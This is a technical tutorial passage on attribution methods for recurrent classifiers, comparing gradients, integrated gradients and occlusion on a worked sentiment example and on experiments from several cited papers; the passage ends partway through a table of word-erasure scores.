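# Attribution for recurrent sequence classifiers: gradients, occlusion and hidden-state distance compared

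## What a recurrent classifier computes and what an attribution score claims

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a vector called the hidden state. At step $t$, it computes a new hidden state $h_t$ from the previous one, $h_{t-1}$, and the current input, $x_t$. A recurrent classifier gives one label to the whole sequence, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, and computes that label from $h_T$, the hidden state after the last of $T$ inputs. An attribution method gives each input position a number, called its attribution score, which is meant to measure that position's contribution to one prediction.

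Attribution is difficult because only the final state reaches the output, and by then the first word's contribution has passed through every later update. According to *NeuroView-RNN* (Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues, 2022), a key problem with these networks is that the quantitative contribution of each step's hidden state to the decision is unclear.

Small recurrent classifiers are still in use, mostly on measurements over time. In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use one to classify the vibrations of milling tools into three stages of wear, then pass the feature attributions to a language model that writes the report for the machine operator. *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder* (2026) classifies automated driving systems from windows of up to 64 time steps, and *Energy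 and Latency First* (2026) includes a recurrent classifier with only 57,665 parameters in a comparison of models for constrained hardware. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) works with text, running a recurrent network over word vectors to predict defaults. However, Sunil and Balasingam (2026), in *An Objective Performance Evaluation of the LSTM Networks in Time Series Classification*, note that convolutional networks and convolutional-recurrent hybrids are now preferred for classifying time series. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a recurrent network remains a strong baseline for a specialised time series with moderate history and limited data.

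### One review, word by word

To process the review "slow but wonderful", the classifier first uses a lookup table to turn each word into a vector, called its embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds of components (300 in the credit-risk model), but this example uses two. The embedding of "slow" is $(-0.8, 0)$, "but" is $(0, 1)$ and "wonderful" is $(1.2, 0)$, so the first component roughly represents tone.

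The plain recurrent network updates its state by

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hx}x_t + W_{hh}h_{t-1} + b_h).$$

Training sets the two weight matrices and the bias vector $b_h$, and the same values serve at every step. The function tanh squeezes each component into the range from −1 to 1. For the example, let $W_{hx}$ pass the word vector through unchanged, let $W_{hh}$ halve the old state, and set the bias and the starting state $h_0$ to zero. No training produced these weights; they keep the arithmetic short. The states are then

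- after "slow": $h_1 = (-0.66, 0)$
- after "but": $h_2 = (-0.32, 0.76)$
- after "wonderful": $h_3 = (0.78, 0.36)$

The output layer multiplies the final state by another weight matrix, $z = Wh_T$, often with a bias added. This gives one logit per class, an unnormalised score. The softmax turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

With weights $(1.5, 0.5)$ for the positive class and $(-1.5, 0.5)$ for the negative class, the logits are 1.35 and −0.99, and the probability of "positive" is 0.91.

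In the plain network an early word fades quickly, because every step multiplies the old state by the same matrix and squeezes it again. Two refinements slow this down with gates, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that scale other vectors component by component. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) also adds a cell state $c_t$, which acts as an explicit memory beside the hidden state. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, set out its update. Stack $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ into one longer vector $v_t$, let each $A$ be a weight matrix and each $b$ a bias vector, and it becomes

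$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(A_f v_t + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(A_i v_t + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(A_o v_t + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(A_g v_t + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new candidate $g_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state to pass to the hidden state $h_t$. The cell state can therefore hold information that is absent from $h_t$ but appears in a later hidden state.

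The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell and makes do with two gates, a reset gate $r_t$ and an update gate $u_t$. With $W_g$ and $U_g$ as two further weight matrices, its update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_t &= \sigma(A_u v_t + b_u)\\
r_t &= \sigma(A_r v_t + b_r)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + r_t \odot (U_g h_{t-1}) + b_g)\\
h_t &= (1-u_t) \odot g_t + u_t \odot h_{t-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate. It stays close to the old state where $u_t$ is near 1, and the candidate barely depends on the old state where $r_t$ is near 0.

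The LSTM and the GRU both multiply old content by a gate at every step, so how much of an early input survives depends on the gate values in the sequence at hand. A gate that stays at 0.9 for fifty steps leaves about half a percent of the original. *Capture Timing-Attention of Events in Clinical Time Series* (2026) therefore overstates the LSTM's advantage when it claims that the LSTM's cell state preserves information across long sequences while the GRU's hidden state is prone to exponential decay.

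Some classifiers use more than the final hidden state. A bidirectional network runs a second pass from the last word to the first and joins the end states of both passes. Others average all the hidden states. Barberan and colleagues give every step's state its own weights in the output layer, which makes it possible to see how much each state adds to a class. This improved accuracy on most of their time-series datasets but lowered it slightly on film reviews (90.1% against 91.9% with one set of word vectors). Attributing a class to individual inputs remains a problem, since the state at step 40 still mixes forty inputs.

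Recurrence has also come back in large language models, in a different form. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, give the general shape of many state-space and linear-attention layers as

$$H_t = H_{t-1}A(x_t) + B(x_t),$$

where the state $H_t$ is a matrix and no tanh stands between one state and the next, which lets the hardware process many steps in parallel during training. Mamba and RWKV, which *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes as compressed recurrent states, are well-known members of this wider family. The states are large: in the experiments of *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) each layer carries 262,144 numbers, against 64 in a layer of the small LSTM from *Energy and Latency First*. Mishra and colleagues trace the poor showing of LSTMs and GRUs in language modelling mainly to this difference in size. State-of-the-art production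 models, they add, commonly interleave recurrent layers with attention layers, which look up earlier positions directly. In such hybrids, according to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the recurrent layers help determine what the attention layers retrieve. The last recurrent state is then only part of what reaches the output, and attribution needs adapting.

### Three questions that look like one

"Which words drove this decision?" can mean at least three things.

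Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Removal measures how the output would differ if the input were absent, by replacing the word with an uninformative vector or deleting it. The distance between each hidden state and the final one shows at which step the state took its final form.

The little network gives three different sets of scores for the same review:

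| Word | Rise in the positive logit per unit of a tiny increase in the tone component | Probability of "positive" lost when a zero vector replaces the word | Fall in distance to the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.63 |
| but | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| wonderful | 0.59 | 0.53 | 1.17 |

The three methods agree about "wonderful" but differ on "slow" and "but". The gradient shows that a small change to the input for "but" would move the output more than three times as far as the same change to "slow", mostly because "but" comes later and its effect is shrunk fewer times before the output. Yet replacing "but" with zeros does not change the probability, because the word affects only the second component of the state, which adds the same amount to both logits. Hidden-state distance still gives "but" a sizeable score because it measures movement towards the final state without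 reference to any class. "Slow" moved the state a long way in the wrong direction, but hardly any of that effect remains by the end of the sequence.

Small changes and removals can also rank inputs differently outside recurrent networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates this with investments of $x_1$ and $x_2$ dollars whose combined value in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An extra dollar earns more in the second investment. But if somebody has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, one for a small change and the other for removal. The gradient can even be zero for an input that accounts for the whole output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the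 example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so a small change at the actual input has no effect.

The terms for this split are inconsistent. Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds local and global attribution, although both concern a single prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, prefer sensitivity and saliency. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reserves "attribution" for methods whose scores should add up to roughly the output. Multiplying a gradient by the input, or averaging gradients along a path from a baseline, estimates an effect relative to that baseline, so the resulting scores belong with removal scores even though their names also refer to gradients.

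Two attribution methods may disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that there is no reason to expect methods that compute different quantities to agree, and that a disagreement is informative only once the settings match.

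The standard for judging any of these answers is faithfulness, the degree to which the scores reflect what the network used. Plausibility is the degree to which they match what a person would expect. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer should care mainly about faithfulness. In this review, the vector for "but" has no effect on the probability, so a removal score of zero is faithful, even though most readers would expect the word to matter.

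### What to settle before computing anything

An attribution score is always for or against a particular class. Ancona and colleagues describe the correct class as the usual target, which is also the predicted class when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, scores for the predicted class show which inputs produced the error, while scores for the true class show which inputs supported the correct answer. The true label is usually unavailable in deployment.

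An attribution score can explain either a logit or a probability, and the choice can change the result. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes attribution methods for often leaving this choice unclear. Zeroing "but" lowers the positive logit by 0.18 and leaves the probability unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show more generally that adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, but changes the logits' gradients if that quantity depends on the input. Two networks with identical probabilities can therefore produce very different logit-based explanations.

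Probabilities have their own weakness. The derivative of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z_i} = y_c(\delta_{ic} - y_i),$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is thus $y_c(1-y_c)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.08 at a probability of 0.91 and 0.001 at 0.999, so a confident prediction shrinks every word's gradient towards zero, though the ranking within the review stays the same.

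Lerma and Lucas generally favour explaining probabilities, especially for methods that average gradients along a path, but would keep logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as the class-activation maps used on images. In the backdoor benchmark, the reverse held: path methods did better on logits and class-activation maps did better on probabilities. Neither source establishes which is better for recurrent networks. With two classes, a sensible alternative is to explain the difference between the logits, which is unaffected by shifts common to both and does not pass through the softmax. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) extends this to any number of classes by subtracting from each output weight its average over the classes. In the example, the weights become $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, and the score for "but" drops to zero on the logit too.

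**Words or components.** Most methods can score every component of a word vector, and Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that a word's score is usually the sum of its component scores. Positive and negative scores can cancel in that sum. Even whole words may be too small a unit. In Du and colleagues' example, "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", a method may correctly mark "dislike" as negative but miss that "not dislike" has the opposite effect.

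Many heatmaps show the squared or absolute gradient, which cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Taking absolute values of the removal scores above would likewise make "slow", which counted slightly against the positive class, look like slight evidence for it.

The baseline is the uninformative input to which an attribution score compares the real input. For word vectors it is often all zeros by convention, but a network may never have learned to treat zeros as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this objection for models that predict text left to right, and uses a mask vector in a model trained with one. Using zeros may do only modest harm in practice. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared baselines on text and found that zero and mask baselines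 did best, while padding and mean baselines did somewhat worse.

When the inputs are measurements, the choice of baseline changes what the score means. Zero may be an ordinary reading. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes a baseline that sets each clinical variable to its median, so that the score reflects how far a value is from the typical one and not merely that a measurement is present. The sign of the score also depends on the baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) gives the example of hippocampal volume in a classifier for Alzheimer's disease. A reader wants a positive score to mean that a larger volume pushes the prediction towards "healthy", but that interpretation is safe only with a suitable baseline.

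A zero vector also leaves the time step in place, so in the example the state still halves where "but" was. Deleting the word moves "slow" one step closer to the end, which lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.91 to 0.89. Sarpong and Commey do not consider dependence on the baseline an error as long as the researcher names the baseline and does not present the result as the only possible one.

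## Scoring inputs by gradients

To compute a gradient score, the analyst first runs the network on the sequence from first word to last, as in an ordinary prediction, and stores every hidden state and gate value because the derivatives depend on them. The analyst then chooses a number $s$ to explain, which can be the logit of the predicted class or, with two classes, the difference between the two logits.

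Backpropagation through time computes the derivatives of $s$ from the end of the sequence to the beginning. It starts with $\partial s/\partial h_T$, which is just a vector of output weights (or the difference between two of them). At each step it computes

$$
\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_{t-1}} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}.
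$$

The first product is the gradient for the word at step $t$. The second passes the derivative back to the previous step, where the same two calculations repeat. In an LSTM, the derivative with respect to the cell state is also passed back. Training uses this procedure to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed. One forward and one backward pass give a gradient vector for every word, however long the review.

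### From a vector to a score

With 300-dimensional word vectors, each gradient has 300 components. The simplest way to combine them into one score is to take the gradient's norm, $\|\partial s/\partial x_t\|$, which equals the fastest rate at which $s$ can rise as the word vector moves. Because the norm is never negative, it does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

The norm can also be large for a word that contributes nothing. In the review "slow but wonderful", with $s$ as the difference between the logits, the norms are 0.15, 0.53 and 1.18, so "but" ranks above "slow" even though it has no effect on the probability. The 0.53 measures how quickly $s$ would change if "but" were given some tone. When the inputs are measurements, the norm also depends on their units. For example, recording a weight in kilograms instead of grams multiplies its gradient by a thousand.

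Gradient times input, the dot product of the gradient and the word vector, has neither problem. It gives −0.12 for "slow", 0 for "but" and 1.42 for "wonderful". *Integrated Gradients* (苏剑林, 2020) derives it from a first-order approximation. If the input moves from $x$ to a baseline $x'$, $s$ changes by roughly the dot product of the gradient and the displacement, and each component's term in that sum is its share of the change. With a zero baseline, the shares are gradient times input, apart from the sign. The score therefore estimates the effect of removing the word, using only the slope at the actual input.

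That estimate can be poor. The three scores add up to 1.30, but replacing all three words with zeros lowers $s$ by 2.33. The gap arises because tanh is already flattening by the time "wonderful" has pushed the tone component to 0.78. 苏剑林 adds that developers can deliberately push a network's gradients towards zero without hurting its accuracy, as they do in adversarial training to make it resist small malicious changes. A small gradient therefore doesn't prove that an input was unimportant.

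Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along a path from the baseline to the input:

$$
\mathrm{IG}_{t,d} = (x_{t,d}-x'_{t,d})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha ,
$$

where $d$ numbers the components of the word vector and a word's score is the sum over $d$. All the words grow together from the baseline to full strength as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. In the example, the scores become −0.38, 0 and 2.71, which add up to 2.33. This property is called completeness, and it holds for any smooth path, because the gradient times the displacement is the rate at which $s$ changes along the path, and adding up those changes gives the total.

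Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method under the name integrated gradients, proves that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. It also gives an example where reasonable methods produce different scores. The output is the smaller of two inputs, one raised from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign the entire change in output to the first input, while averaging over the orders in which the inputs could be raised assigns half to each. The paper considers preferring one result to the other somewhat subjective.

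*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that attribution methods that give each input one score cannot express how a value at one time changed the effect of a value at another, and that versions of these methods designed for time series share this weakness. The argument is sound, but it applies to every method compared here. For example, each method will give "not" and "dislike" separate scores, which won't show that "not" reversed the effect of "dislike".

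### Why early inputs get small gradients

Chaining the backward steps together gives the gradient for an early input in a single line:

$$
\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_T}\left(\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.
$$

Each factor in the brackets is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one state's components with respect to those of the previous state. In the plain network, the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(1-h_k^2)\,W_{hh}$, the recurrent weights scaled by the slope of tanh. That slope is at most 1 and falls towards 0 as the state approaches −1 or 1.

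The number of factors grows with the distance from the end, so small differences per step compound. After 20 steps, a factor of 0.5 per step leaves about one millionth of the gradient, a factor of 0.9 leaves 12%, and a factor of 1.1 makes the gradient nearly seven times larger. The same word can therefore get very different gradient norms at the beginning and end of a review.

The LSTM's gates slow this down without preventing it. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, work out the LSTM's Jacobian and drop the terms that contain recurrent weight matrices, which die out over many steps if the largest eigenvalue is below 1. What remains is

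$$
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t ,
$$

from which they conclude that the forget gate controls how much of the gradient survives. The conclusion is right, but multiplying this expression over many steps exaggerates the loss. Content that stays in the cell passes through the output gate and tanh only once, at the end, so along that route the gradient shrinks by the product of the forget gates alone. Forget gates of 0.99 leave 37% after 100 steps.

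### Forgotten or only hidden

A tiny gradient for an early input is accurate if that input really has almost no effect on the final state. In the example network, every step at least halves the difference between any two states, whatever the words are. Changing a word 20 steps before the end can therefore move the final state by no more than a millionth of the difference it first made, and a removal score would be tiny too.

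The gradient understates an input's influence when the network has stored that input in a saturated unit. Suppose a tanh unit feeds back to itself with weight 3 instead of 0.5. If the first input is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, the unit settles at 0.995 or −0.995 respectively. The final state depends entirely on the first input, but tanh is so flat at these values that each step multiplies the gradient by 0.03. The same problem occurs with gates. A word that completely shuts a forget gate may determine the outcome, but the gate's slope is then almost zero, so the word gets almost no gradient for shutting it.

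Integrated gradients can in principle recover such an input, because the path also passes through the region where the unit is not saturated, but in practice the calculation may miss that region. When 20 steps follow the first input, nearly all the change in the final state happens within about the first billionth of the path, so a sum over 100 evenly spaced points misses it. The scores then do not add up to the change in $s$, so the analyst can at least detect the error.

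Ismail and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates forgotten inputs from hidden ones, although they treat both as one problem, "vanishing saliency". They generated sequences of Gaussian noise, with 100 steps and 100 features per step, and marked the class by adding 1 to a block of features or subtracting 1 from it. The block was in the first 30 steps, in steps 30 to 70, or in the last 30. They trained several networks and compared each network's map of absolute gradients with the data, using weighted Jaccard similarity, an overlap measure on which a blank map scores 0.

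| Network | Early block: accuracy / overlap | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4% / 0.000 | 98.6% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7% / 0.000 | 53.2% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.013 |
| LSTM with max-pooling | 99.9% / 0.002 | 100% / 0.001 | 100% / 0.002 |
| LSTM with mean-pooling | 99.9% / 0.007 | 100% / 0.038 | 99.9% / 0.033 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100% / 0.048 | 100% / 0.048 | 100% / 0.045 |
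| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100% / 0.103 | 100% / 0.124 | 100% / 0.110 |

On the early block, the plain LSTM's accuracy is close to chance. It never learned to use the first 30 steps, so a map that leaves them blank is correct. On the middle block, its accuracy is 98.6%, so it must use steps 30 to 70, because all the other steps are noise. Yet the overlap is again 0.000. The two maps look the same, and only the accuracy shows that the first is faithful and the second is not.

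The overlap measure compares the map with the absolute value of the data, including noise, so even a perfect map of the block would score well below 1. As written, the formula also depends on the overall size of the gradients, so faint maps score badly even if their peaks are in the right place. A second measure, the distance from a reference with ones in the block and zeros elsewhere, also depends on scale. A blank map scores exactly 1 on this measure, and the plain LSTM scores 1.006, 1.003 and 0.985.

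The bidirectional result is also odd, because a network whose backward pass ends at the first time step should handle the early block easily. Its failure suggests that the classifier used the hidden states from both directions at the last time step, where the backward pass has processed only one input.

The brain-scan experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that gradients can score important inputs too low in real data. Networks had to identify which task a person was performing from brain-activity measurements taken during the task and the rest period that followed. Training on the rest period alone gave only chance accuracy, so it contained nothing useful, yet more than 70% of the measurements that the LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from rest. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the measurements that a modified network ranked highest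 lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM depended more on measurements that its own gradients had ranked low.

The modified network uses the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose, input-cell attention. At each step the LSTM receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far instead of the current one. If $X_t$ stacks the inputs up to step $t$, the weights and the mixture are

$$
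A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_tX_t .
$$

Each row of $A_t$ is one set of weights over the inputs, and in the experiments the researchers average the mixtures from the different rows into a single vector. This attention connects the last step directly to the first input, so the gradient no longer has to pass through every state in between. The connection has to exist throughout the sequence. When the researchers added attention only to the last ten steps, the gradients lasted somewhat longer and then vanished as before.

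Adding attention changes the model, so it cannot be used to explain a decision by an existing LSTM. The retrained network is a different classifier and may rely on different inputs. It may also be less accurate. When the block's position varied from example to example, accuracy with input-cell attention was 77.6%, while self-attention and both kinds of pooling reached 100%.

### Pooling and the middle of a long text

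Pooling, a more common change to the architecture, also shortens the gradient's route. Mean-pooling averages all the hidden states, so each state gets a direct share of the gradient. Max-pooling takes each component's largest value across the sequence and sends that component's direct gradient to the step where the value occurred.

*Why and when should you pool?* (Maini, Kolluru and colleagues, 2020) reports gradient measurements for bidirectional LSTMs on four collections of texts longer than 100 words. In the unpooled networks, gradients were smallest in the middle of the text, where words are furthest from either output. After training on 500 film reviews, the gradient norm in the middle had dropped to about $10^{-6}$. When the forget-gate bias started at a low value, the norm in the middle was about $10^{-15}$ times the norm at the ends. The pooled networks had nearly level gradients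 across the text from the start of training.

These are gradients of the training loss with respect to hidden states, whereas attribution needs gradients of a class score with respect to inputs. With two classes, the loss gradient is the logit-difference gradient multiplied by a factor that is the same at every position, so the comparison between the middle and the ends still holds.

The gradients partly recovered with more training, but often too late. With 1,000 training examples, the unpooled network reached 95% training accuracy while the gradient in the middle was only 0.005 times the gradient at the end. The ratio was 0.69 for max-attention, a pooling method that Maini and colleagues introduce. They argue that the unpooled network fits the training data using the first and last few words before its gates have learned to let gradients through.

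If so, the small gradients in the middle are mostly accurate, and two further tests support this. Maini and colleagues surrounded each film review with random Wikipedia sentences until two-thirds of the text was irrelevant, then trained networks on 10,000 of these examples. With the review in the middle, the unpooled network scored 50.3%, no better than guessing, while the max-attention network scored 86.8%. The unpooled network scored 85.9% when the review was at the right-hand end. They also replaced short runs of words with an "unknown" token in topic classifiers and measured the change in the model's confidence. The unpooled network responded mainly to the ends of the text, while the pooled networks showed no such bias.

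But level gradients do not guarantee a useful map. In the experiments by Ismail and colleagues, the max-pooled LSTM was almost perfectly accurate, but its overlap was at most 0.003. Like input-cell attention, pooling must also be chosen before training, so it cannot be used to explain a network trained without it.

### Settings for integrated gradients

With two classes, the choice between the probability and the logit difference does not affect rankings by the gradient norm or gradient times input. It can affect rankings by integrated gradients, because the two gradients differ by a factor of $y_c(1-y_c)$, which varies along the path. This factor is largest where the probability is 0.5, so scores computed from the probability mostly reflect the part of the path near that value. The logit difference has no such weighting and is the safer default.

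The software approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points, each needing a forward and backward pass. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but an LSTM translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses 100 for recordings of brain activity. No fixed number is safe for a recurrent network because a storing unit can switch very sharply. For every explained sequence, the analyst should compare the sum of the scores with the actual change in $s$ and increase $m$ until they agree.

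For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends the zero baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, with the zero vector as the extreme case. In the translation system, the researchers zeroed only the words and kept the sentence's start and end markers, which is sensible for any classifier trained with such markers.

Choosing a baseline is harder for time series. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers an explicit baseline useful because it makes clear what question is being asked, but warns that an average state may never occur in reality. Even a path between two realistic states can pass through impossible ones, where the network's gradients mean little. The EEG comparison tries two baselines, one of all zeros and one of random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, and checks how stable the explanations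 are. Running both is a precaution that takes little extra effort.

With a zero baseline, multiplying the gradient by a negative input correctly flips the sign of the attribution. For example, "slow" has a tone of −0.8 and a positive gradient, so its score is negative, which marks it as evidence against "positive". *Right on Time* (2024) objects to this flip and multiplies by the input's magnitude instead. That would turn "slow" into evidence for "positive", and the scores would no longer add up. If zero is an arbitrary point on the scale, the better solution is a different baseline.

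### Other paths for sequences

Much recent work still averages gradients but changes where they are taken. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists variants that blur the input progressively, move through points with small gradients, or average over baselines drawn from the data. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines on the straight line from the original baseline to the input, and shows that this needs only one path integral, with more weight on gradients near the input. The scores then add up to the prediction at the input minus the average prediction along the path, instead of the full change from the prediction at the original baseline.

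Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use an integration path that introduces the broad structure of an input before its detail. They test it mainly on images and concede that neither their path nor the straight line guarantees faithfulness.

The most relevant variant for recurrent classifiers is TIMING. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, make two objections to the zero-baseline path. It scales all readings down together, so the pattern over time stays intact and the method never tests what happens when that pattern breaks. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data. Their method scales only some of the readings and holds the rest at their real values. Let $M$ be a mask with ones for the readings to scale and zeros for those to keep. The gradients then come from the points

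$$
\alpha\,(M\odot x) + (1-M)\odot x .
$$

A reading's score is its value times the average gradient over $\alpha$ and over many random masks that include it. The masks consist of segments of consecutive readings, by default 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps, so that stretches of the series stay intact. The method draws a new mask at each point of the path, so it needs about as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients.

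TIMING does not guarantee completeness. Each mask implies a different baseline, so the scores need not add up to the change in the prediction, and the analyst can no longer use their sum to check whether the number of points is sufficient. The benefit varies by dataset. In tests on GRUs, Jang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring readings one by one and measured how much the prediction moved. TIMING roughly doubled the result of integrated gradients on one industrial dataset, but on hospital mortality it scored 0.366 against 0.342, with a standard error of 0.021 on each. TIMING also does not shorten the chain of Jacobians, so if the network shrinks differences at every step regardless of the input, an early reading gets a small score on any path.

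*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) explains why a prediction has changed. If a patient's estimated risk of sepsis rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%, ordinary scores at the last step still highlight the readings that made the risk high, but the doctor wants to know why it fell. The paper's method, SWING, uses the window of readings from one step earlier as the baseline. Its path passes through the real windows in between, which keeps it close to the kind of data the network was trained on. SWING averages over two baselines so that the scores add up to the change in the prediction between the two times. A reading that stays at the same high value throughout gets a score of zero because the path never changes it, even if it is the main reason the risk is high.

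## Scoring inputs by removing them

Gradient times input estimates how the output would change if a word were removed. A removal score measures that change by running the network again without the word. The procedure needs only the network's outputs, so it works for any classifier. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces the procedure to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), who used it to explain individual predictions, and to Zeiler and Fergus (2014), who called it occlusion sensitivity.

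### The procedure and its settings

The analyst runs the network on the whole sequence and records $s$, the number to explain. To score the word at step $t$, they remove it, run the network again and subtract the new value of $s$ from the old one. A positive score means the word raised $s$. If the network runs only forwards, the states before step $t$ stay the same, so the second run can start from $h_{t-1}$.

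Occlusion puts a baseline vector in the word's place, so the sequence keeps its length. Omission deletes the word and closes the gap. For "slow but wonderful", with $s$ as the difference between the two logits, the scores are:

| Word | Occlusion with a zero vector | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| slow | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| but | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| wonderful | 2.81 | 3.29 |

The two scores for "slow" are equal only because this network has no biases and starts from a zero state, so a zero vector at the first step leaves the state unchanged. In a trained LSTM, the gates still depend on their biases and the previous state, so the network can forget old content or store new content while it processes a zero vector.

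To occlude an input, the analyst must choose something to replace it with. In text, the usual replacements are a zero vector, the vector for an "unknown" or mask token, and another plausible word. In a time series, they include zero, an average of nearby readings and random noise.

The analyst can also remove several neighbouring words at once. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, remove every window of $N$ words that contains word $t$, one window at a time, and average the changes:

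$$
\phi_N(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[s(x) - s\big(x \text{ without words } t-N+j \text{ to } t+j-1\big)\Big].
$$

They apply this to GRU and LSTM classifiers, with both zero vectors and deletion, and take $s$ to be the logit.

Other researchers measure the change in probability instead. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, note the advantage that a word's scores for all the classes sum to zero. A word therefore can't count in favour of every class at once, as "but" does on the logits. But as with gradients, the scores shrink when the network is confident. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, avoid both problems, and with two classes they equal the logit difference. On that scale, a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 counts as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.09.

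### Erasing words from three recurrent networks

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on film reviews with five classes, from very negative to very positive. They erased one word at a time and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct class $c$:

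$$
I(w) = \frac{\log P(c\mid x) - \log P(c\mid x \text{ without } w)}{-\log P(c\mid x)}.
$$

The formula in the paper has the subtraction the other way round, which would give important words negative scores, but the reported values fit the order shown here. Li and colleagues averaged each word's score over all the test examples that contained it:

| Word | Plain network | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
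|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 0.74 | 5.59 | 9.46 |
| wonderful | 0.70 | 3.29 | 9.52 |
| hated | 4.34 | 3.51 | 6.56 |
| love | 1.00 | 1.79 | 1.68 |
| disaster | 0.02 | 3.36 | 3.73 |

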